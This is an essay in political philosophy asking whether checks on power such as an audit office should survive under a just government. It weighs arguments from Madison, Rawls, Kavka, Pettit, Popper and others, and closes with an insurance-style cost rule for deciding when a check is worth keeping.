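# Whether Checks on Power Should Remain Under a Just Government

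## What counts as a check, and what a just political order means

Checks on power are arrangements that let one person or body restrain a stronger one. Courts strike down laws, legislatures refuse funding, auditors publish what a ministry spent, and newspapers report what ministers would prefer to keep secret. Liberal political thinkers have long treated checks as a defence against bad rulers. More controversially, they also hold that a society should keep them when its rulers are good. The arguments over this second view come mostly from political philosophy and constitutional theory. They also apply to the companies that build the most capable AI systems and the governments that use them, since both may ask the public to trust them because of their good record.

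Suppose a government that everyone agrees is just proposes to abolish its audit office. The office examines the public accounts and publishes its findings, and for twenty years it has found nothing wrong. It costs money, and civil servants spend weeks each year answering its questions. The minister proposing this is honest and has no hidden motive.

One objection to closing the audit office is that the clean record has several possible explanations. Officials may have been honest, they may have behaved because they expected an audit, or the auditors may have looked in the wrong places. Twenty years is also a short period. If a serious fraud had a 5 per cent chance of happening in any given year, and the office always caught it, there would still be about a 36 per cent chance of a clean record over twenty years (0.95^20). Honest officials also make mistakes, which an audit can find. Without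 the office, citizens might still have honest accounts, but they would have only the government's word for it. A later government with something to hide would also have little reason to set the office up again.

These replies rest on different assumptions about who might go wrong, and when. Whether some of them succeed depends on what "just" means.

### The four forms of a check

A check is an arrangement that lets one actor block, expose, punish or reverse what a more powerful actor does, without needing the more powerful actor's permission. An adviser whom a minister can dismiss for unwelcome advice fails the last condition and so is not a check. James Madison applied the same test to salaries in *The Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution. If judges depended on the legislature for their pay, he argued, their independence in every other respect would be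 "merely nominal". By that standard, an audit office that the government can close with an ordinary vote is a weaker check than it looks.

A veto blocks a decision before it takes effect, as when an American president refuses to sign a bill. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu distinguished this power of "rejecting" from the power of "resolving", which is the power to make a decision or amend someone else's. He wanted a hereditary chamber of nobles to be able to reject tax laws but not write or amend them, because someone might gain a great deal by corrupting the nobles on such laws.

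Disclosure makes conduct known and leaves it to others to act. Montesquieu thought a legislature should be able to examine how the executive had carried out its laws, but not to halt the executive. He counted this as an advantage over ancient Crete and Sparta, whose chief magistrates gave no account of their administration. An audit office also works by disclosure. It does not stop payments or punish anyone, so its effect depends on the voters, legislators or prosecutors who read its reports.

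A sanction imposes a penalty after the act. Impeachment is the classic example. In the England that Montesquieu described, the House of Commons accused the king's ministers and the House of Lords tried them. The political theorist Jacob Levy notes in *The Separation of Powers and the Challenge to Constitutional Democracy* that this power seemed to be growing in the eighteenth century and then fell into disuse in the nineteenth.

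Reversal undoes an act that has already taken effect. A court does this when it strikes down a statute under judicial review.

Legal theorists often define checks more narrowly. In *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice* (2013), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron says the principle of checks and balances requires one governmental body to concur in the actions of another, and so allows it to refuse. This definition fits a veto well but disclosure badly, because the government doesn't need an auditor's or a newspaper's agreement to act, and a newspaper is not part of the government.

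### Separation of powers, elections and the rule of law

Waldron distinguishes the separation of powers from checks and balances, though many people use the terms interchangeably. The separation of powers divides the functions of government among a legislature that makes general rules, an executive that carries them out, and courts that decide whether a particular person has broken them. For Waldron, much of its value lies in the order in which the branches act, which would matter even if no branch could stop another. Before the state acts against someone, a legislature must have made a rule that applies to everybody, and a court must have found that this person's conduct falls under it.

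Waldron takes one argument for the separation of powers from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. Legislators who must live under their own laws have a reason to make tolerable ones. They lose that reason if they also control prosecutions and trials, because they can then keep the burden of those laws off themselves.

Unlike the separation of powers, checks do not require each institution to keep to one function. An agency that is half court and half regulator can restrain a ministry as well as a pure court can. The two principles can even conflict, since a president who checks the legislature by vetoing bills is taking part in legislation. Abolishing the audit office would remove a check but leave the legislature, the executive and the courts exactly as separate as before.

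Levy treats the accountability of the executive as part of the separation of powers because, on his account, independent courts cannot make a system constitutional if a prime minister can have opponents seized with impunity. His disagreement with Waldron is partly about terminology. Waldron's usage suits the audit-office case better because it isolates what the government wants to remove.

Elections also restrain rulers, and in a loose sense they are a sanction. But they come only every few years, and voters must give a single verdict on everything a government has done. Voters can judge only what they have learned, often from auditors and reporters. Madison called dependence on the people the "primary controul" on government, but wrote that experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions", including the internal division of government.

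Checks can also frustrate voters, because a second chamber or a court may block what a majority wants. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that tighter constitutional limits on the majority make citizens' liberties more secure against it, but also weaken citizens' control over those who hold power, which itself endangers liberty. In his view, the limits should be tightened until the next small step would add as much danger to liberty as it removes.

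The rule of law is a standard for how officials use power. Rawls defined it as the regular and impartial administration of public rules and derived several requirements from it. The law must not demand the impossible. Courts must treat like cases alike, and they may punish only what a published law already forbade. Judges must be independent, and nobody may judge his own case. A government could meet most of these requirements through self-discipline, even if nobody could compel it to, but independent judges come close to being a check. Rawls also pointed out that officials can administer unjust rules regularly and impartially. An audit office serves a partly different purpose, because a ministry can waste a great deal of money without breaking any rule.

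### Three readings of "just"

On the most demanding reading, a political order is just when everyone, including rulers, does what justice requires. Rawls worked out his principles of justice mainly on this assumption, which he called strict compliance. In *Why Strict Compliance?* (2021), the philosopher Simon Căbulea May describes it as the assumption that institutions are perfectly just and every person acts as justice requires in upholding them. May admits that this is a puzzling place to start, since nobody sets speed limits or workplace safety rules by supposing that everyone will obey them. He defends it on the ground that people who cooperate can demand that one another follow the rules, so a theory must settle what each person is entitled to demand before it settles how to respond when someone falls short. This is a reason to assume full compliance when working out what people owe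 each other, but not when deciding whether to keep an auditor.

If full compliance does hold, the auditors will find no fraud, and the twenty clean years are what we should expect. People can still make honest mistakes, and they can still doubt one another, since everyone can comply without everyone knowing it. Rawls argued that citizens who share a sense of justice may still lack full confidence in one another. Some suspect that others are not paying their taxes and feel tempted to stop paying their own, so a voluntary income tax would be unstable. Penalties remove the suspicion, even if the state never has to impose them.

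Rawls was writing there about the state's power over citizens. Extending the argument to an office that watches the state is an inference, though a fairly short one, since a taxpayer who can doubt his neighbours can also doubt the treasury. Rawls also insisted on weighing the disadvantages of an enforcement agency, including the taxes that pay for it and the risk that it will wrongly interfere with people. On this reading, the benefits of the audit office in catching mistakes and reassuring the public have to outweigh these disadvantages.

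A second reading requires only that the institutions are just and most people comply. This is close to what Rawls called a well-ordered society. In such a society, everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others accept them, and the main institutions generally satisfy those principles and are generally known to do so. That definition allows for lapses, and Rawls wrote of self-interest making people's "vigilance against one another necessary". But he then added strict compliance as a further assumption, so "most people comply" fits his definition of a well-ordered society but not the theory he built with it.

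Here the audit question becomes largely empirical. A few officials would steal if they thought nobody was looking, and the audit office may be the reason they don't. Twenty reports with no findings cannot show how many thefts the office prevented. The government would need other evidence, for instance from departments the auditors rarely visited.

On the third reading, "just" means only that the people now in office are good, while the institutions around them may be strong or weak. Rawls reports a tenet of classical liberalism that seems to favour such rulers. It holds that anyone forced to choose between the political liberties and all other liberties should prefer a good sovereign who respected the other liberties and upheld the rule of law. But this comparison assumes that the sovereign is good and ignores succession. The ministers' honesty is good evidence about next year's accounts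 but poor evidence about the accounts in twenty years, under people nobody has yet chosen, so the case for keeping the office rests mostly on concerns about their successors.

### Hume, Montesquieu and Madison

Many of the phrases people still use in this argument come from three eighteenth-century texts, each of which claims less than its most famous line suggests.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, endorsed a maxim he attributed to political writers, that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who pursues only his private interest. The National Constitution Center dates the essay to 1741 and traces Alexander Hamilton's use of the maxim to it. Hume thought the maxim was true in politics but "false in fact", which he found strange, and he explained the difference by how people behave in groups. Concern for honour restrains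 individuals, but members of a party can count on their own side's approval for whatever serves the party, and they soon learn to ignore their opponents. An assembly also decides by majority, so if most members act from self-interest, the whole body acts as though none of them were honest.

Hume also did not claim that formal vetoes hold a constitution together. In his account, the House of Commons could have taken every other power in Britain by attaching conditions to its grants of money, and the king's right to refuse laws was little more than a formality. The Commons held back mainly because the crown's supply of paid offices gave members a private interest in the existing balance, though "the honest and disinterested part of the house" also helped. So the balance he admired depended on patronage and on some people who were not knaves. His argument is strongest against anyone who would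 abolish the audit office because the present ministers are good. If the good will of rulers is a country's only security, he wrote, it has "no security at all". He also observed that the crown's power always rests with one person, and that because its holders differ in ambition and ability, a balance that suits one may not suit the next.

Montesquieu comes nearest to the question of good rulers. He wrote that experience shows everyone with power is apt to abuse it and push it as far as it will go, and that "virtue itself has need of limits". His remedy was to arrange matters so that "power should be a check to power". The aim was a kind of liberty he described as the tranquillity of mind people have when they believe they are safe and need not fear one another. His evidence was the conduct of actual rulers, and he offered no argument about a society in which everyone is just.

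Montesquieu did not demand complete separation of powers either. *Montesquieu's Day in Court* (2026), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that he wrote of a "certain distribution" of powers and praised an English constitution whose branches overlapped. He insisted that nobody should hold all three powers and that judging should be separate from the other two. But he thought of judges as temporary panels with almost no political power, so he is a poor authority for judicial review. He also opposed any trial of the king, arguing that a legislature able to try him would itself become arbitrary. And he relied heavily on intermediate powers such as the nobility. His two legislative chambers checked each other partly because one represented nobles and the other commoners, a social division that many modern states lack.

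Madison conceded in his essay that if angels governed, "neither external nor internal controuls on government would be necessary". Philosophers dispute whether that is true. Madison was concerned with governments of ordinary people, where "ambition must be made to counteract ambition" by giving each department both the constitutional means and the personal motives to resist the others.

He did not conclude that more checks are always better. He doubted that the executive should have an absolute veto, because its holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might treacherously abuse it on extraordinary ones. He also thought that a majority of citizens, as well as rulers, could oppress people, and he hoped that a large republic would contain so many different interests that an unjust majority would rarely form. That danger remains even if the ministers who want to close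 the audit office are beyond reproach. Their voters may want public money steered towards themselves, and an auditor's report is one way everyone else would find out.

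## Whether checks are needed when nobody would abuse power

Madison claimed that a society of angels would need no government and, less famously, that a government run by angels would need no controls. A minister could use the second claim against the audit office. Many writers treat both claims as obvious. Higgs's *If Men Were Angels* (2007) introduces them with the words "perhaps everyone will agree".

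The philosopher Gregory Kavka accepted neither claim. In *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995), he argued that even a society of angels would need a government. In a footnote, he said he planned to argue against the claim about governing angels in a book called *Governing Angels*, but he never finished it. He died in February 1994, aged 46, when the book was well along, according to an obituary reprinted on a philosophy blog, *Gregory S. Kavka, Philosophy* (2010). Readers who want to know whether a government of angels would also need checks have to work that out from his premises and from other writers.

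No society exists in which nobody would abuse power, but imagining one helps identify any reasons for checks that do not depend on distrusting the rulers. A government cannot rebut those reasons by pointing to its own honesty.

### Kavka's argument for a government of the blameless

Kavka's angels are human beings with ordinary minds who never do anything blameworthy. He defined a government as a group within a society that claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of coercion and has enough power to maintain it. This definition normally excludes street gangs but includes rebels who effectively run a region, since it doesn't require that a government deserve to rule.

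His argument begins with the claim that honest people with limited knowledge can disagree about how far a moral principle extends, or how it applies to a particular case. Suppose two villages share a river that runs low in summer. Neither is greedy, and both have thought carefully about the water. One believes it belongs first to whoever has farmed there longest, and the other believes it belongs to whoever needs it most.

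Most angels would talk it over and compromise, but Kavka thought some would sincerely rank another value above agreement. He called such a person an uncompromiser, someone "who will not settle a first-order dispute except on his own terms". Uncompromisers get their way whenever they meet people willing to compromise. Kavka assumed that people tend to adopt dispositions that work, so uncompromisers would multiply until they mostly faced one another and their disputes went unsettled. He adapted this from Richard Dawkins's account of "cheats" and "suckers" in *The Selfish Gene*, but with dispositions spreading through learning rather than genes.

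For example, suppose each angel scores outcomes by her own moral values: 3 if a dispute ends on her terms, 2 for a compromise, 1 for a deadlock and 0 if she gives way completely. Refusing to compromise scores 3 rather than 2 against an angel who compromises, and 1 rather than 0 against one who refuses. Because refusing is always better by one point, eventually everyone refuses and scores 1, although each would have scored 2 if all had compromised.

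Kavka called this decline inevitable, which seems too strong. The result depends on deadlock being better than giving way. If a deadlock scores −1, because the crops die while the villages argue, giving way becomes the better policy once more than half the population refuses to compromise. The population would then settle at about half who compromise and half who refuse. If people met at random, a quarter of their disputes would still end in deadlock.

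Kavka considered ways for angels to prevent this without a government. Some might become "avengers", his counterpart to Dawkins's "grudgers", who cooperate until somebody fails to cooperate with them. He thought a population might alternate between mostly uncompromisers and mostly avengers over the very long run. Angels might also promise to accept binding arbitration. Kavka replied that those who rank some other value above keeping promises would either refuse to promise or break their word when that value was at stake. Forcing them to obey the arbitrator would amount to a government.

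He argues that a government ends these disputes because it can enforce a settlement. Each side can then expect the other to honour even the terms that the other dislikes, and the threat of punishment gives even a reluctant angel a reason to give way.

### The case that just people need no state

Brennan and Freiman (2022), in *Why not anarchism?*, argue that a society of fully just people would have no state at all. They borrow the example of a camping trip from the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen. The campers share what they have, keep the rules and help anyone in need, although any of them could break the rules with almost no risk of punishment. Then their behaviour gets worse. One camper demands a guarantee that the others will do their share, so two campers take up sharp sticks, enforce the rules and collect payment for it. Another camper accuses someone of stealing apples on thin evidence.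 The camp comes to resemble a state only as the campers grow suspicious and hostile. Freiman had defended a similar view in an earlier book, *Unequivocal Justice*. According to the Mises Institute's review, he argued there that the state has no role to play if everyone behaves with perfect justice.

Brennan and Freiman object to a body that monopolises coercion, but they do not claim that just people would live without rules or institutions. They think voluntary arrangements could settle the disputes that worried Kavka. For example, a man who wants to nap in his hammock could pay his neighbour to give up noisy woodworking. If she values the woodworking more than he values the nap, she will turn the money down, which also settles the dispute. Baseball players and their teams already take honest disagreements about salaries to private arbitrators.

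They also doubt that uncompromisers are angels, because good people would stop being stubborn once they saw that it was forcing others to create a state. *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, a post on the blog *Bleeding Heart Libertarians*, makes the related objection that Kavka's argument works only if it is permissible for people to fight over their disagreements, it is permissible for others to stop them, and a state is the best way to do so. The post concedes that bizarre cases might meet all these conditions but doubts that ordinary ones would.

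Kavka has a better reply here than his critics allow. In *Prime Justice*, Estlund (2017) imagines two families who each need the same scarce medicine to save a relative's life. He suggests that without a fair solution, both might permissibly refuse to back down. The case is sad but not far-fetched, and it shows that serious conflict can arise without anyone being wicked. It doesn't show that only a state could provide the fair solution, since a trusted arbitrator might do as well. The philosopher Eric Cave also replied to Kavka in a 1996 paper, *Would Pluralist Angels (Really) Need Government?*, where "pluralist" angels are ones whose moral values differ.

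Brennan and Freiman also raise an objection that is more relevant to checks. If uncompromisers exist, they will want to control the state. Creating a state moves their quarrel into elections, where the winners can impose their views on everyone else. Brennan and Freiman offer this as a reason not to create a state, but for anyone who accepts Kavka's argument, it is also a reason to put checks on the resulting government.

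In the river example, suppose the village that favours the oldest farms wins control of the government. Its leaders take no bribes and believe they are acting justly. They could still leave the other village without water because of a principle that reasonable people reject. A court that could hear the other village's case, or a second chamber that could delay the decision, would protect that village from honest leaders who are sure they are right. Kavka's critics can reply that leaders who refuse to compromise would ignore the court too. But Kavka's angels are supposed to give way when somebody can enforce a settlement, so a court whose rulings others would enforce could bind the leaders as the leaders bind everyone else.

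Brennan and Freiman think the evidence on each side is speculative and that we should therefore favor anarchism by default, because coercion always needs a justification. Even if they are right, this default does not count against every check, since an auditor who publishes figures coerces nobody, though the power to demand those figures may involve coercion. A society without a state could still have people who examine the common fund and tell everyone what they find.

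Marxists who expect the state to wither away reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Kavka treated their view as a version of Madison's idea, in which the state gradually disappears after a communist revolution as a new, unalienated kind of person emerges. Friedrich Engels focused more on the state's institutional role. He thought the state existed so that one class could hold down another, so it would lose its function when classes disappeared, and the administration of things would replace the government of people.

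But administering things involves decisions that can go wrong. A planner who overestimates the harvest can leave a city short of grain without favouring any class. The end of class conflict might remove the main motive for oppression, but the city would still benefit from someone who could question the planner's figures.

### Honest mistakes by honest rulers

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that even a society of angels would need legal institutions if the angels could be wrong, as Lukina (2026) explains in *Angels, Demons, Us*. They would disagree about values and policies, so they would need a legislature and an executive to settle on common rules. They would need courts to resolve disputes about what the rules mean and to decide cases the rules leave open. They would also need a system of remedies, because they could misread the facts or the law and harm each other by accident.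 Raz thought they would obey without any threat of punishment.

Part of this comes from Raz's general theory of authority. He held that an authority is justified when people who follow its directives act better on the reasons that already apply to them than they would by judging for themselves. A body of experts on dangerous materials may meet this condition. A rule about which side of the road to drive on may also meet it, since drivers care much more about everyone choosing the same side than about which side it is.

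Lukina compares Raz's angels with those of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, and the comparison shows that a society can need government without needing checks on it. Aquinas's angels also live under authority, because higher angels understand more and guide the lower ones. But except for the one moment when some of them rejected God, they cannot be wrong about anything within their natural knowledge, so they need guidance but no appeal court. Raz's angels need both, because those who make the rules and judge the cases are as fallible as everyone else. Raz's argument is about law in general, so applying it to checks on rulers is an inference, though a fairly direct one.

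Whether morally perfect people would need checks depends on what "morally perfect" means. Brennan and Freiman describe someone who gives a dehydrated stranger a bottle marked "water". The manufacturer has filled it with poison by mistake, and the stranger dies. The person who gave the bottle is blameless but may still have done the wrong thing. If perfect people never do the wrong thing even by accident, a reviewer would have nothing to correct. If they are only blameless, they can still make mistakes that a check could prevent, as an inspector at the bottling plant could have saved the stranger's life. The second meaning is the relevant one for any real government, because people of good character can still be wrong about the facts.

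The inspector needs some power even when the minister is perfectly honest. An adviser with no power over her would be enough if she recognised the mistake, because she would then correct it. But she may look at the same evidence as the adviser and honestly conclude that there was no mistake. If she makes the final decision, her judgement prevails in exactly the cases where it is most likely to be faulty. The decision will often be better if it is made by someone who is new to the case and hears the other side.

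Review does not always reduce honest mistakes. Suppose an honest pensions office decides 1,000 claims and gets 40 of them wrong. A review panel corrects 30 of these but wrongly overturns 10 good decisions, which leaves 20 errors. If the panel wrongly overturned 50 good decisions, there would be 60 errors, and claimants would have been better off without it. The result depends on the panel's judgement and on whether it has information the office lacked, not on anyone's honesty. A panel that relies on the same mistaken records will miss the errors they caused.

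A reviewer looking for honest mistakes needs separate information and a reason to look hard, but not the rival ambitions that Madison relied on. Careful review may be difficult to keep up where nobody would abuse power, because people who know their rulers are honest may be tempted to approve whatever the rulers propose.

### Rawls on public assurance

Rawls's taxpayers are all just, but they doubt one another. Each is willing to contribute only if they believe that enough others will. This isn't selfish, because one person's contribution to a flood barrier does no good if nobody else pays. People in a large society cannot watch one another, so they need public evidence that others are complying. Rawls thought that in normal circumstances only an effectively enforced rule could provide it.

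Brennan and Freiman answer with a scheme called a dominant assurance contract. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and an organiser asks people for $100 each. If too few people sign up, everyone who paid gets their $100 back plus a $10 bonus. If enough do, the project goes ahead, and each contributor receives a benefit worth more than $100. So someone who expects the project to fail should contribute to collect the bonus, and someone whose money might make the difference should contribute to get the benefit. People may still hold back when they expect others to cover the last few shares, especially in a project with millions of contributors. Brennan and Freiman reply that people who are just don't want a free ride and will gladly pay once they see others paying.

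They add that a state faces the same difficulty. A citizen who will not contribute without assurance may also decline to study the issues before voting, since she cannot be sure that other voters will do so. They also doubt that the problem would arise, since people know that all human beings are mortal and would presumably notice if all were just.

The comparison with mortality is weak. People see others die, but honest accounts look much like accounts that hide an undiscovered fraud to anyone outside the treasury. The contract scheme has a similar problem. Brennan and Freiman consider the worry that the organiser might run off with the money, and suggest starting with small projects to build trust. But contributors can learn from a small project only if they can find out what happened to their money. Somebody has to count the pledges and show where the funds went, so the scheme seems to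 need something like an auditor even without a state.

This makes assurance a better argument for disclosure than for a veto or a penalty. Citizens who wonder whether the treasury is honest need to see reliable accounts, and a power to block spending would do little more to reassure them. They could also doubt the auditor, so it helps to publish the underlying records, which lets different people check different parts. The argument applies even if every official is honest, but not if citizens already know for certain that everyone complies, because they would then have no use for the evidence.

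### What an ideal society can show about a real one

Estlund offers a way to identify institutions that exist only because people behave badly. He calls a standard "concessive" if it applies only because somebody does wrong. For example, leaving a borrowed bicycle unlocked is wrong only because there are thieves. He calls the standard that a society's basic institutions would have to meet if all individuals and groups did everything morality requires "prime justice". People could still decline to do good deeds that go beyond their duty. Estlund doubts that prime justice would do away with contracts, laws, police or even jails.

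The audit office guards against fraud, much as a bicycle lock guards against theft. This reason for having it is concessive, because it would disappear if nobody would ever steal. The office also finds arithmetical errors, and this reason is not concessive, because honest clerks make mistakes too. A single institution can therefore have both kinds of reason for existing.

Estlund also explains why a concessive reason can fully justify an action. In his example, Professor Procrastinate ought to accept a book review and write it, but he would not write it even if he accepted. Given that, declining is fully the right thing to do. In the same way, a society with some dishonest officials is fully right to audit them, even if a better society would not need to. Proving that a perfectly just society would have no auditors therefore does not justify closing the audit office in a society that is not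 perfectly just.

Levy (2016), in *There Is No Such Thing as Ideal Theory*, objects to theorizing about justice under wholly ideal conditions. He compares it to building a theory of aerodynamics on the assumption, common in introductory physics, that there is no friction or air resistance. Aerodynamics is about how air acts on moving things, so that assumption removes its subject. Politics and justice, he argues, are about moral friction in the first place. He also points to English common law, in which remedies for particular wrongs often came before any general statement of rights. Judges learned what people's rights were partly by dealing with breaches of them.

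Brennan and Freiman list Levy among the philosophers who think a perfectly just society would need no state. They quote his remark that taking strict compliance seriously would assume away the crime that justifies the state's control of force. But Levy thinks a theory that assumes away so much is no longer about justice, and he does not recommend statelessness as an ideal. Estlund would reply that questions of justice can arise without vice, since two blameless people can both want most of the water in a stream, and somebody must decide how to share it.

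Levy is right to object when someone tries to design an entire constitution for perfect people and then apply it to real ones. The purpose here is narrower, and Levy allows that assumptions such as full compliance can be useful when people use them carefully and justify them. Assuming that nobody abuses power, while leaving error, ignorance and disagreement in place, can show which reasons for a check depend on bad motives, but not how much of each kind of check a real country should have.

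### The kind master and the harmless ruler

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks unchecked power is a harm in itself, whatever its holder does with it. He belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which understands freedom as the absence of domination. Free people, he writes, "can walk tall, and look others in the eye". One agent dominates another to the extent that it has "a power of interfering" in the other's choices and the other does not control that power. The central example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave can do as he likes only because the master allows it.

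A just ruler without checks would have much the same relation to citizens as the kind master has to the slave. Pettit applies the point even to a society of moral people without a state, where the rich and powerful would not interfere with anyone but their neighbours would still depend on their goodwill. On this view, the ministers who want to close the audit office would injure citizens simply by increasing their own uncontrolled power, even if they meant to use it well.

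The example of the kind master is persuasive, but it combines several problems. The slave risks future abuse, because the master may lose his temper, go bankrupt and sell him, or die and leave him to a cruel heir. The slave may also spend his life anxiously pleasing the master because he cannot be sure what the master will do. And the law treats the slave as property, which is degrading in itself. To test Pettit's view fairly, we have to remove the risks and the anxiety and see what problems remain.

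If everybody knew for certain that a ruler would never interfere wrongly, change his mind or have a successor, Pettit would still say that he dominates his subjects, because he could interfere if he wanted to. Many people will find this much less troubling than slavery. It is hard to say what the subjects lose in their daily lives if he will never use his power to interfere wrongly. They can still object to their standing, because he has power over all of them and they cannot make him answer for what he does. Someone who thinks equal standing matters for its own sake will count that as a wrong, unlike someone who cares only about what happens to people.

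In *Domination and Enforcement*, Guillery accepts that Pettit has identified something that matters but notes that people also care how likely others are to interfere. He adds that if justice requires people to avoid domination, morally perfect people would agree on rules that prevent it as far as possible. It seems to follow that a ruler who could accept checks but refused them would not be fully just on Pettit's account. This gives republicans a direct answer, but it will not persuade anyone who starts with a different idea of justice.

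A more technical objection is that nobody can escape domination. In an argument Guillery reports, Thomas Simpson observes that a group can have a power that none of its members has alone. Strangers on a beach, for example, can form a human chain to rescue a swimmer. Likewise, a large enough group of citizens could always combine against one person. Pettit relies on the people to restrain the state. But Simpson argues that a people strong enough to do that is also strong enough to oppress any individual, so controlling the state replaces one dominator with another.

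Frank Lovett and Pettit reply that a group has the relevant power only if it is ready to act. Its members must know that they share the wish to interfere and know how to act on it together. A crowd of strangers usually lacks both kinds of knowledge. They argue that a good constitution can make it hard for citizens to combine against an individual while keeping them ready to protest against an abusive government.

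Guillery doubts that the two abilities can be separated so neatly. Citizens who have organised themselves to defend the constitution may later come to believe, wrongly, that it permits them to persecute a minority, and they will still have the organisation and mutual trust to do so. He thinks republicans can answer Simpson better by objecting only to unequal domination. If each citizen is as exposed to the others as they are to him, nobody has inferior standing.

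Even then, Guillery argues, a state would be no better than the best possible stateless society. Dispersing power and protecting minorities make it less likely that the state as a whole will decide to oppress someone. But enough officials acting together could still override those protections, and one citizen could stop them only with the help of many others. In a stateless society of moral people, neighbours would be just as willing to help someone resist a powerful bully.

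His argument weakens the claim that checks could free citizens from dependence on other people. But he accepts that constitutional checks may adequately reduce particular officials' power to use the state for their own ends. A citizen who depends on a minister's goodwill gains something when a court can overrule the minister, even though the citizen then depends partly on the judges. Pettit's view therefore supports checks on a single ruler or a small group better than it supports the hope of controlling the state as a whole.

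### Which reasons need a risk of abuse

| Reason for a check | Does it need a risk of abuse? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring and catching fraud | Yes | Some official might steal if nobody were looking |
| Protecting against worse successors | Yes | Later rulers might be less just |
| Correcting honest mistakes | No | Rulers are fallible and reviewers have good separate information |
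| Restraining sincere rulers with contested views | No | Reasonable people continue to disagree |
| Giving citizens assurance | No | Citizens cannot already be certain that others comply |
| Ending dependence on a ruler's goodwill | No | Uncontrolled power is bad even if nobody misuses it |

The reasons for checks that do not depend on a risk of abuse differ in strength. The need to correct mistakes requires the fewest assumptions, since it depends on neither a special theory of freedom nor the idea that morally perfect people would be stubborn. It also applies to every government there has ever been. The need for assurance is almost as strong a reason, though it mainly supports disclosure. The worry about sincere rulers is serious wherever people disagree deeply about justice, and it supports courts and second chambers more than auditors. The argument from domination applies most widely,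 because it would count against even an unchecked ruler who never made a mistake, but it depends on a view of freedom that many philosophers reject.

None of these reasons proves that a particular check is worth what it costs. Audits prevent fewer losses when officials are honest, so a country might reasonably spend less on them. But a minister's honesty alone would not justify closing the audit office. He would have to show that his officials make few serious mistakes, or that they find and correct their own, and the public would need someone outside the ministry to confirm it.

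## The insurance argument

Most people who defend checks expect somebody to abuse power sooner or later, and they compare a check to an insurance policy. A householder whose house has never caught fire has not wasted her premiums, because she bought protection against a fire she could not rule out. By the same reasoning, twenty clean audits are no more a reason to close the audit office than twenty years without a fire are a reason to cancel the policy. Unlike Pettit's objection to domination, this argument needs a real risk that power will fall into bad hands, so it depends on facts about governments. It has six premises:

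1. Citizens cannot be sure that their present rulers are just.
2. Rulers change, and a later one may be worse.
3. Unchecked abuse of power does great or lasting harm.
4. Citizens cannot build checks once they need them.
5. Checks cost little compared with the harm they prevent.
6. Checks work when someone calls on them.

Either of the first two premises is enough to establish a risk, but the argument needs all four of the others. For example, if citizens could set up an audit office on the day a thief took over the treasury, they would have no reason to pay for one now.

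### Popper, Shklar, and Brennan and Buchanan

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the argument its best-known modern form in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought Plato had misled political philosophy by asking "Who should rule?" The question invites answers such as "the wise" or "the good", and people who believe they have found such rulers see little point in restraining them. Popper argued that rulers have rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, and have often been below it. He preferred to ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage.

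Popper's question covers honest mistakes as well as crimes because it includes incompetence. His main safeguard was the power to dismiss a government without bloodshed, which elections provide. He also compared institutions to fortresses, which need a good garrison as well as a good design. By that reasoning, an audit office staffed by timid auditors would be a weak check, however well it was designed.

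Delmas (2006), in *Liberalism and the Worst-Result Principle*, turns a similar idea into a test for constitutions. A state should organise itself to avoid civil war and tyranny, which she considers the two worst things that can happen to it. She thinks people with very different ideas of justice can accept this test, provided they give priority to basic liberties and are pessimistic about human nature. Reducing one danger can increase the other, since a government strong enough to prevent civil war may also be strong enough to oppress its citizens.

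The political theorist Judith Shklar started from the victims of power. In *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989), she argued that liberals should first try to prevent public cruelty and the fear it causes, and leave grander hopes for later. Hall explains in *Complacent and Conservative?* (2023) that Shklar thought the gap in power between rulers and ruled gives everyone some reason to fear every government, all the time. Her aim was what she called "damage control", and her remedies were the "constant division and subdivision of political power", voluntary associations that can resist the powerful, and vigilant citizens.

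Critics on the left, including Samuel Moyn and Katrina Forrester, think this aim is too modest. They say it leads liberals to settle for avoiding horrors and give up on reducing inequality. Hall replies that anyone who takes the intimidation of weak people seriously will find much to condemn in existing democracies. Shklar also pointed out that poor and weak people usually suffer most when officials abuse power. A loss that looks small when averaged across a whole country may be catastrophic for the few thousand people who bear it.

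The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan gave a more technical argument in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They recommended designing constitutions as if all politicians were selfish, without claiming that all of them are, because the harm grows faster than the misconduct. Suppose the public's loss equals the square of the percentage of the budget that a ruler diverts. If one ruler diverts nothing and the next diverts 10 per cent, the losses are 0 and 100, which average 50. A ruler who diverted the average amount, 5 per cent, would cause a loss of only 25. Someone who designs rules for the average ruler would therefore underestimate the average harm by half. Unchecked offices may also attract the people who most want to exploit them, which would make misconduct more likely.

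Worst-case reasoning can go too far. The economist Pierre Lemieux (2018) recommends a "maximin" rule of choosing the arrangement whose worst outcome is least bad. He wants to limit the state so tightly that even the worst people could do little damage in power. But a strict maximin rule ignores how likely the worst outcome is, so it would justify accepting almost any sacrifice to make that outcome slightly better. One of Lemieux's readers objected that few people would run the rest of their lives this way. Most householders, for example, insure against fire but do not spend half their income on it.

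### A rule for weighing the cost

A rule that takes probability into account is to keep a check if

p × e × L > c

Here p is the chance in any year that an abuser gains power, L is the loss that would follow without the check, e is the share of that loss the check would prevent, and c is the burden the check imposes each year.

With invented figures of 2 per cent for p, 100 for L and 0.3 for e, the audit office prevents an average loss of 0.6 a year (0.02 × 0.3 × 100), so it is worth keeping at any cost below that. If the government then fills the office with loyal supporters who overlook most wrongdoing, and e falls to 0.05, the office is worth only 0.1 a year. It has lost five-sixths of its value, though its budget and staff may look the same as before.

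An event with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 45 per cent chance of happening at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.98^30), and constitutions often last longer than that. A government with four years left in office may reasonably feel that it can ignore such a small yearly risk.

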